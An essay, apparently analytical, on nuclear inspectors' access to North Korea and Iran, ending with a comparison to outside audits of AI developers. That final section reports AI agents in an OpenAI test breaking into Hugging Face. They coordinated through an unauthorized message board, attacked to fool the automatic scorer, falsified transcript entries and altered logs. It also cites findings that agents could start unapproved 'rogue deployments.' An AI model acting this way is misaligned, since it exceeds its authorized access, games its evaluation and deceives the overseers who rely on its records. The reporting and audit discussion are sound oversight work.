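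The freeze missed uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. Enrichment needs no reactor, and the centrifuges fit in ordinary-looking buildings. The inspectors at Yongbyon were there to watch the listed plants and had no practical way to search the rest of the country. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president, later wrote that the nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. The agency held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea after 1994, but none resolved the main questions about the old plutonium.

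### How the freeze ended

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to an enrichment program in talks with James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state. North Korea later denied the admission. The consortium suspended oil deliveries from December, and on December 12 North Korea said it would restart its plants because the oil had stopped.

The agency argued that the safeguards agreement was separate from the freeze, so inspectors had a duty to stay even if the freeze was over. Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, sent a list of the seals and cameras they still needed. North Korea replied that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that between December 21 and 24 North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras at the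 reactor, the fuel pond, the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant. On December 27 the government told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to depart on December 31.

That broke the agency's continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of where the material was. On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Other members disputed this but never formally ruled on it. At later treaty meetings, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate out of sight instead of deciding whether it was still a member. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council took no action. That summer, North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods, and in October 2006 it tested its first bomb.

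### The inspectors' second stay

After the test, North Korea agreed in February 2007 to shut down Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and political concessions, under a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. It readmitted inspectors that July, and in June 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

The inspectors were there to monitor the shutdown, under terms narrower than the safeguards agreement. The talks broke down in late 2008 over how to check North Korea's account of its plutonium, particularly whether it would agree in writing to let inspectors take samples. North Korea had learned in 1992 what samples could reveal, so it would have had good reason to resist. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea expelled the inspectors within days and tested a second weapon the next month. It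 tested again in 2013, twice in 2016 and once in 2017.

### Watching from outside

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since then. It relies on satellite pictures and open sources, including photographs the government publishes. This can work well for buildings. Analysts saw construction start on a new hall at Yongbyon in December 2024. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, said in June 2025 that the hall resembled an enrichment plant at Kangson, near the capital. On June 3, 2026, Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, toured a new enrichment plant, and state media published pictures.

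The agency matched those pictures to satellite images taken during construction and concluded in August that the hall was a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The hall could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. But the agency could not determine how many were complete or how much they were being used, according to Bénin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l’AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d’enrichissement d’uranium à Yongbyon* (2026).

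In the IAEA's most recent account, Grossi told the Board on November 18, 2026, that an extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon had gone up since mid-September and was complete on the outside by late October (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*). Without access, the agency has little advantage over a well-equipped newsroom, and NK Pro, a commercial news and analysis service, had already reported the upgrades in September (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*).

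Estimates of how much uranium North Korea enriches are much less reliable than descriptions of its buildings. VERTIC, a British verification research group, thinks the known plants could together produce about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for 15 bombs at 25 kilograms each, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). The figure depends on how many centrifuges are running and how well they work, which nobody outside the country can measure. The number of plants is also uncertain. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that North Korea was running four, but in his 2026 statements Grossi named only those at Kangson and Yongbyon. In April 2026 Grossi put the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads", according to Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons*.

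North Korea also chooses which rooms to show in the photographs. It has a motive to look strong, as Saddam did toward Iran, so pictures of full halls deserve some skepticism. Still, the photographs of Kim's visit gave the agency its first look inside the new plant.

### Security, profit or the bomb

On one reading, North Korea had limited goals, security and recognition, and went back to weapons when the United States didn't keep its side of the deal. Leon Sigal argued in *Disarming Strangers* (1998) that it cooperated when Washington kept its promises and retaliated when it didn't. North Korea had many grievances. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors, but workers didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. Congress was hostile, and oil shipments were often late. The United States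 kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000, and in January 2002 President Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil".

On the greedy reading, North Korea kept demanding more for concessions on the same nuclear complex, Yongbyon. It froze the complex in 1994 in exchange for oil and reactors, shut it down in 2007 for oil and diplomatic concessions, and in 2019 offered to dismantle it for relief from the main UN sanctions. It kept its promises at the sites inspectors were watching while breaking them elsewhere. The failed talks of 2019 fit this reading, since the offer covered Yongbyon but not the enrichment plant that American officials suspected elsewhere. North Korea's demands may also have grown simply because a state with bombs has more to bargain with.

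The last reading is that North Korea had decided on the bomb before any inspector arrived and used agreements to gain time. It hid plutonium from its first declaration, destroyed the evidence in the reactor and acquired centrifuges during the freeze. The freeze itself counts against this reading, because a government determined to have as many weapons as possible, as soon as possible, would hardly have abandoned its largest plutonium reactor for eight years, although it might have done so to avoid an American attack.

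Deciding to build the bomb would not make North Korea a total spoiler in Stedman's sense either, because a government might want the bomb only to survive. Such a government would refuse every offer that required disarmament but still be open to agreements about testing or the size of its arsenal.

Two kinds of evidence would help separate the readings. If North Korea decided to enrich uranium before the United States fell behind on its promises, the claim that it was merely retaliating would be much weaker. But the timing is poorly documented. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that he had only moderate confidence that a production-scale program existed. In 2010 North Korea showed an enrichment hall to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. This proved that it had the technology by then, but not when it had decided to get it. Samples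 from the two waste sites would show whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms of plutonium before 1992, but no inspector has ever taken them.

The best available test of the limited reading is what North Korea did as its own deadline approached. The IAEA estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to verify the old declaration. The consortium planned to deliver the key reactor components in mid-2005, and verification had to be finished first, so the work had to begin between mid-2001 and mid-2002. North Korea would not even discuss a program of work, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). This is evidence against the limited reading, but it is not decisive, because North Korea could answer that the reactors were already years late and that it had no reason to give up its secrets on schedule.

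Hecker's *Hinge Points* (2023) combines the readings, arguing that North Korea pursued diplomacy and the bomb in parallel and that American decisions, including abandoning the freeze in 2002, repeatedly pushed it toward the bomb. This seems the most plausible view of the 1990s, when North Korea was hedging and still responded to what it was offered, though the internal records that could settle the argument are in Pyongyang. Its position has hardened since. Kim has said he would talk if the United States dropped its hostility and respected North Korea's nuclear status, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who helped negotiate the safeguards agreement, told NK News that inspectors might return only as part of a "package deal".

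### A treaty that a violator can leave

Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but it can leave even if they reject them. The standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state is a member. A government could therefore build enrichment plants under inspection, with the trade and technical help that membership brings, and then leave once inspectors asked awkward questions.

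North Korea gained little from the treaty in this way, since it built its plutonium plants largely by itself. It gained more from threatening to leave. Its 1993 withdrawal notice turned a dispute with inspectors into direct negotiations with the United States, and the oil and the promise of reactors followed. Iran has since made the same threat.

Changing Article X would need the approval of most members, including all five recognized nuclear powers and every member on the IAEA's Board, so most proposals try to make leaving less rewarding. In 2004 France and Germany suggested that a state should remain answerable for violations it committed before it left. In 2009 Security Council Resolution 1887 affirmed this and committed the Council to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also encouraged exporters of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back, and to require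 that inspections of it continue after the buyer's safeguards agreement ended.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wanted the Council to go further and adopt a binding resolution in advance, covering any state that the IAEA had found in non-compliance. If such a state withdrew, its existing nuclear material and equipment would stay under inspection, and the Council would treat a refusal as a threat to peace. He reasoned that permanent members might accept a general rule before they knew which of their friends it would affect. The Council has not adopted the proposal. Many states without nuclear weapons also regard withdrawal as a sovereign right and resist new burdens while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

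None of these measures would have kept inspectors at Yongbyon. North Korea cut the seals and ordered the inspectors out two weeks before it announced its withdrawal, while the safeguards agreement was still in force. Suppliers could not have reclaimed plants that North Korea had built itself. A binding rule might have made it harder for the Council to do nothing in 2003. The prospect of penalties could deter a limited or greedy government that was weighing the consequences of leaving, but it would do much less to deter one that had already decided to leave.

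The more useful precaution against such a government is to limit what it has when it leaves the treaty. A state with power reactors and imported fuel would need years to build a bomb, whereas one with a reprocessing plant and a stock of spent fuel would need months. The two Koreas agreed on this precaution in January 1992, when they signed a declaration renouncing reprocessing and enrichment plants, but North Korea kept the reprocessing plant it was then finishing at Yongbyon.

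## Iran since 2018: inspectors lose access

Like the Korean declaration of 1992, Iran's nuclear deal of July 2015 tried to limit what a state would own if it ever quarreled with inspectors. Iran signed on to the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union (EU). Iran could still enrich uranium, but only to 3.67 percent, which suits power reactors, and it could keep no more than 300 kilograms. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to make the material for one bomb, so that inspectors could raise the alarm well before it finished.

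### The 2015 deal's access rules

Ordinary safeguards cover declared nuclear material at declared plants. The 2015 deal let inspectors follow the whole supply chain. They could monitor uranium mills for 25 years and centrifuge-part workshops for 20, and could visit the Natanz enrichment plant every day. Iran also agreed to apply its Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement that gives inspectors short-notice access to places beyond the declared plants. It agreed to tell the agency about any new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

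The deal allowed at most 24 days to settle a request for access to a disputed site. The agency would first explain its suspicion and ask for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and Iran could propose another way to settle the question. If the two had not agreed within 14 days of the request, a Joint Commission of the deal's eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to do it.

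The United States, the three European states and the EU could together overrule Iran, Russia and China, because a decision needed only five of the eight votes. No comparable procedure backed the special inspection that North Korea refused in 1993. If Iran still refused, any of the other states in the deal could complain to the Security Council. The earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Under this mechanism, known as snapback, Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran.

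Critics complained that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site, but uranium is hard to remove completely. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before it let inspectors take samples, and the inspectors still found traces of enriched uranium. The critics had a better case about weapons work that uses no uranium, such as computer modeling or tests of explosives, because Iran could have moved the equipment within that time.

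### What changed when the United States left

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Inspectors kept their access, and Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year. But the withdrawal had already weakened the dispute procedure, because the Europeans now had only four of the five votes they needed and would have had to win over Russia or China for the fifth.

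Iran started to exceed the enrichment limits in 2019. In early 2020 it refused to admit inspectors to two undeclared places where they suspected past nuclear work. The Board of Governors called on Iran to cooperate in June, and under that pressure it let inspectors into both places by the end of September. They found traces of processed uranium at each.

In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's past research on nuclear weapons, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran's parliament then ordered the government to cut back inspections unless sanctions ended. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule requiring early notice of new nuclear plants. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear sites, but they lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

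### Continuity of knowledge

Cameras in storerooms and seals on containers show that nobody has moved the uranium since an inspector last measured it. As long as the record has no gaps, inspectors can rely on old measurements and check only what has changed. The agency lost this continuity of knowledge in North Korea in 2002. If someone switches off the camera, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement and have to find the material and measure it again.

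In February 2021 Grossi tried to prevent a gap in the record through a temporary arrangement. The cameras in the workshops would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings. It would hand them over if sanctions ended and erase them otherwise. Iran never handed them over. In June 2021 an explosion, which Iran called Israeli sabotage, hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and destroyed one of the cameras. The camera's recordings were missing when inspectors later examined the remains. In June 2022, after the Board criticized Iran again, Iran removed 27 cameras that the agency had installed under the 2015 deal. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would be unable to reconstruct the record.

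Inspectors can recover from a gap in access more easily for uranium than for centrifuges. They can weigh and sample uranium, then compare the total with what the plants took in and sent out. For centrifuges made out of sight, they would have to rely on the maker's production records. The IAEA could give no figure for Iran's centrifuges in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its June 4 report to the Board, because it had not entered the workshops since February 2021.

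Inspectors kept a fairly good record of the uranium for much longer, although Iran barred several of the team's most experienced members in 2023. As late as November 2024, Grossi described the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz as under regular inspection (IAEA, 2024).

### The strikes of June 2025 and the Cairo agreement

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran told the agency the same day about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged an immediate visit, but the agency canceled it after Israel began bombing on June 13. The United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. The agency still does not know exactly where the fourth plant is.

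The agency's last estimate was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on the morning of the first strikes. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms and estimated the remaining 8 from the plants' operating records. The stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The law put the Supreme National Security Council in charge of access, according to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August. On September 9, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspecting every declared site, including the bombed ones. Iran also promised a report on what had happened to the material there.

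In October and November the agency carried out ten inspections, three at Bushehr and seven at other undamaged facilities in Tehran. Iran did not open any bombed site or deliver the report. On November 20 the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

The cancellation changed less than one would expect. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that Iran kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites that winter. By late February they had visited all of these at least once except Karun, a power plant in early construction with no nuclear material. The bombed sites stayed closed, as they had been while the agreement was in force.

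### After February 28, 2026

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on February 17 and 26, and technical discussions were due to start in Vienna the following week. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency stopped all its inspections for the second time in nine months.

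The IAEA returned to Bushehr in early June. Later that month the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. On September 1 the agency reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage," quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days later the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

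Nothing had changed by the end of November. On November 13 Grossi asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" toward inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was permanently over. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not verified Iran's for more than 17 months.

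### Whether war suspends the duty

Unlike North Korea, Iran does not claim to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a letter of February 2, 2026, it argued that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its security. It said cooperation could grow if the threats ended. Gharibabadi said in November that the agency probably wanted to enter the bombed sites to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iranian officials have also accused the agency of helping the attackers, an accusation Grossi "vigorously" rejected, according to The National (2025).

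Grossi replied to the letter the next day, saying that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. He offered to discuss procedures that took account of Iran's security, but got no answer. The United States, Britain, France and Germany take the same view of the law. In a joint statement in September, they called safeguards obligations "not optional", and in November they told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented a visit. The EU (2026) answered the charge of bias by restating its support for the agency's "professional, independent and impartial work".

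The agency has the better legal case. The safeguards agreement has no clause that suspends it in wartime, and it provides for emergencies by requiring a special report "without delay" when nuclear material may have been lost. Iran could write that report in an office in Tehran. Danger at the bombed sites also can't explain why Iran did not take up the agency's offer to examine the plans of the fourth enrichment plant at the atomic energy organization's headquarters.

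Iran's security argument is stronger than its legal one. An honest report would tell the Board's 35 member governments, including the United States, where the uranium is. The attackers could use that information without having a spy in the inspection team. Grossi could not guarantee that a location would be safe from bombing once Iran had disclosed it.

Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, added another condition on November 29. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* quotes him as saying that the agency could not demand inspections while it was "unwilling to condemn military attacks". On the first day of the June 2025 strikes, Grossi had reminded the Board that its members' own resolutions treat attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the UN Charter. He has also said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack such sites. These statements already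 come close to what Eslami wants, so a formal condemnation alone would probably not reopen the sites.

### What each kind of pressure did to access

Board resolutions have a mixed record. The one in June 2020 helped get inspectors into two sites, but Iran removed cameras after the June 2022 resolution and canceled an agreement after the one in November 2025. Threatening a resolution sometimes worked better than passing one. In September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned resolution after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. The Board tends to vote when cooperation is already failing, though, so Iran might have taken some of these steps anyway.

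After the June 2025 finding, the Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes. When it did report Iran, Iran neither opened a site nor carried out the retaliation it had threatened. Russia and China tried to stop the Council from meeting on the matter in October. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

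The threat of sanctions probably won one visible concession from Iran, the Cairo agreement. Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day snapback process on August 28, 2025, and offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed the agreement twelve days later. The Europeans judged this insufficient, and the sanctions returned on September 28. If they had not used the mechanism by October, their right to do so would have expired.

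Once the sanctions were back, the Europeans had nothing similar left to threaten. The sanctions did not end inspections of undamaged sites, which continued that fall, but they did not open any of the closed sites either. Iran calls the return of the sanctions void, and Russia told the Security Council that the mechanism had never been validly activated, according to the UN's transcript of the meeting, *Non-proliferation*. The restored resolutions also require the agency to verify that Iran has stopped all enrichment, and the agency has had to say in each report that it can't.

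Military attacks reduced inspectors' access the most. Inspectors visited the enrichment plants regularly before the June 2025 strikes but never got back in afterward. The strikes also prevented the visit to the fourth plant, which was probably the agency's best chance to see it. Inspectors still visited nearly every undamaged site before the second attack in February 2026, but afterward they saw only Bushehr. The second attack reduced the number of sites they visited more than the November 2025 resolution had.

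The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating, and supporters would say that access therefore matters less. The damage surely set Iran back, but the agency can't tell how far because its inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuges in 2021 and of its enriched uranium in 2025. Physicists measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 190 units from natural uranium, but only a little over 2 from 60 percent uranium. For its 60 percent uranium, Iran had therefore done about 99 percent of the work before the strikes. A few hundred of its better centrifuges could finish enough for one weapon in a few weeks, if Iran still has the machines, the uranium and somewhere to run them.

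### What satellites could and could not show

Satellites have given the agency most of what it knows about the bombed sites. They showed the damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz in March 2026 and the wreckage of a heavy water plant later that month. They can also show inactivity. According to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026), Grossi told the Security Council on October 27 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025. The article adds that this undercut Trump's case for the war.

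Satellite images don't show what is inside a tunnel. Iran had stored much of its 60 percent uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in early 2026 the agency saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance. They could have been clearing rubble, strengthening the doors or moving uranium, which is kept in canisters small enough to go by truck. The Straits Times reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but no inspector has confirmed it.

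The finding that nobody has rebuilt the damaged plants is also limited to places the agency is watching. If Iran wanted to enrich in secret, a small plant in an ordinary-looking building would be a better choice than Fordow, which is widely photographed. The agency cannot monitor the fourth enrichment plant by satellite because it does not know where the plant is.

### Fear, bargaining or a bomb

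The evidence that Iran refuses inspections out of fear is that its refusals follow the bombing fairly closely. It opened nearly all its undamaged sites within eight months of the first strikes and kept the damaged ones shut. Inspectors were in the country when the 2025 attack came, and the 2026 attack came two days after a round of talks. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press, argues that transparency is the surest protection against attack and that a regime with nothing to hide would let inspectors in. Iran's experience in 2025 contradicts the first claim, since the attackers bombed the plants that inspectors visited. Iraq's record contradicts the second, since Saddam refused inspection when he had almost nothing left to hide. But fear of bombs can't explain why Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, or why it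 spent years failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites.

Bargaining explains the 2021 decisions better, since Iran openly offered the camera recordings in exchange for sanctions relief. It also fits President Masoud Pezeshkian's statement in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran's other conditions include an end to the American naval blockade, war reparations and the release of frozen assets. A greedy spoiler in Stedman's sense should have reduced its demands as its losses grew, but Iran's demands increased even after the death of its leader and the loss of its main plants. This is only moderate evidence against the greedy reading, because some of the new demands may be opening bids and others are grievances that did not exist in 2021.

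The third possibility is that Iran has decided to build a weapon. No other state without nuclear weapons has made 60 percent uranium, and Iran has no convincing civilian use for 440 kilograms of it. Araghchi said on November 21 that giving up the enriched uranium was a "red line". But Iran has stayed in the treaty, though it has threatened to leave, and has not visibly tried to rebuild. American intelligence officials reported in 2026 that they had seen no effort to restore enrichment. Iran may want to keep the option of a bomb without yet choosing to build one, which would explain both the red line and its caution.

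Evidence from before 2026 about Iran's aims is also less useful now. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Outsiders disagreed about how much it restrained him, but his successors may not feel bound by it, and they have seen two attacks that a bomb might have deterred. In Stedman's theory, a change of leader can change a spoiler's type, though not necessarily to one that is easier to deal with.

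The three readings lead to different predictions about what Iran will do if the war formally ends. Eslami says that Iran would then have no problem readmitting inspectors to every site. A frightened government would do so, perhaps slowly, while a bargaining one would ask for something more and one building a bomb would find another reason to wait. These predictions can't be tested yet, because Trump has said he is considering further strikes. If inspectors do get into the tunnels at Isfahan, they will have to weigh and sample every canister again. Any shortfall from 440.9 kilograms could be under the rubble or could have been moved by Iran, and inspectors would need access to other sites to find out which.

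## AI developers: outside audits by invitation

Iran keeps inspectors out despite its legal duty to admit them. Most AI companies have no such duty outside the European Union, where the AI Act gives regulators some power to demand access.

One of the best-documented auditors is METR, a nonprofit in California that tests what AI models can do without human help. It takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments since March 2023 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR labels these "no company involvement", but that doesn't mean the companies refused.

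### What an auditor needs, and who has it

At a minimum, an auditor must be able to send the model questions and tasks and read its answers. Anyone with an account can do this with a released model, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased one or switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. An auditor who tests a model with its filters on learns how well the product resists misuse but little about what the model could do if someone got around the filters.

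An auditor can learn more from a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, than from sending it questions. With the weights, they can retrain the model to see whether its safety training can be undone, and can study its internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that testers who only send questions can miss serious failures. These testers can report that they failed to make a model do something, but they have weaker grounds for claiming that nobody could. Developers who don't publish their weights guard them closely, because anyone who copies them has the model.

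Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers keep the raw text and usually show customers only a summary, partly because rivals could train their own models on it. Without the raw text, an auditor can see that a model deleted a file but has little evidence of whether it did so by mistake. Even the raw text may leave out what drove the model's choice.

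Logs record what models have done inside the company, where staff often use the most capable ones before anyone outside sees them. Without logs, an auditor can't tell how often something happened or when it began. To explain why a model behaves as it does, an auditor also needs to know what data the developer trained it on and how. Developers treat these details as trade secrets. Staff know which logs exist and what the company knew at the time, but they usually need their employer's permission to talk.

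In July 2026 METR asked for nearly all of this. The Decoder reported METR's view that anyone investigating a serious incident should be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and see training data. A day after METR published the proposal, its investigators arrived at OpenAI's offices, where they got some of the access it had asked for.

### OpenAI lets investigators in

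Earlier that month OpenAI had been testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed it the next day, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the IT company noze. On July 29 OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, would assess the models' behavior.

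METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Its staff answered questions, and the company provided about $400,000 of free model use.

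OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. When the investigators asked how the company had put the data together, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. They then pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set. A company trying to hide as much as possible would hardly have done that, though OpenAI still decided what the fuller set contained. Even with six days, each investigator would have had to read about 70 very long transcripts a day, so they had AI models do much of the reading.

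OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, but checking that claim was outside the investigators' remit. Their seven questions were all about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, listed what the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and remedies. The agreement also excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May, and their intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The most serious of these intrusions happened on July 19, and noze notes that no outsider had investigated it.

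OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It let METR describe the scope and terms of the work, and when it removed something, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers so. METR stated at the top of the document that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI allowed only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning for intellectual property reasons, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own account before publication, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their work informed its analysis.

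METR also admitted that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside audits, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack went beyond their assignment, but they only rarely showed an intent to deceive people. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The main participant was an unreleased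 internal model.

The investigators could not run that internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most useful experiment, which was to rerun the test with only solvable tasks. That would have helped to show whether the impossible tasks had caused the behavior.

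Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. They were right about its scope, since OpenAI chose the period and could decline to invite METR again. The findings look more reliable, because they are embarrassing to OpenAI and METR published the limitations of its work. But OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on August 5, so readers can't tell whether the company would have let METR reveal something equally damaging that it had not yet admitted. Two experts called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined this incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

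### When the company supplies the evidence

Almost everything the investigators examined came from OpenAI's computers. Log files contain no physical evidence like the isotopes that exposed North Korea's false declaration. Whoever controls the server can delete or alter a line, and an auditor who sees only a copy may be unable to tell.

There is no evidence that OpenAI altered any records, but its agents did. Greenblatt reported that more than 96 of the transcripts, a little over 7 percent, had false entries showing a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot. The agents also tried to edit past records and changed some logs. On the days they could examine, the investigators found no case in which the agents had reached the originals from which OpenAI produced its transcripts.

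The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the models they used for much of their reading. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR wrote, in a passage noze quotes, "We cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied" or gave a misleading picture. In one case, a model reviewing a transcript did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. A second reviewing model then suggested that the first had overstated the problem. METR saw no outright lies. Another company's model might have been safer to use, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process transcripts it considers secret.

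Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in and published its own timeline, so OpenAI could not have changed the main facts without contradicting the victim. When agents stay on the developer's own servers, as they did in the July 19 intrusion, no outside victim has a second set of records.

Auditors could borrow an idea from the IAEA's seals. As a company's servers wrote each log, they could send an outside body a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone edited it. An auditor could later check the logs against the fingerprints, which would expose any changes but not activity the company never logged. Tracking AI chips, as some have proposed, would add another measurement that doesn't come from the company's own files.

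### Refusals that nobody hears about

A few months before the Hugging Face attack, METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without the staff's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could have started such "rogue deployments" on a small scale, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

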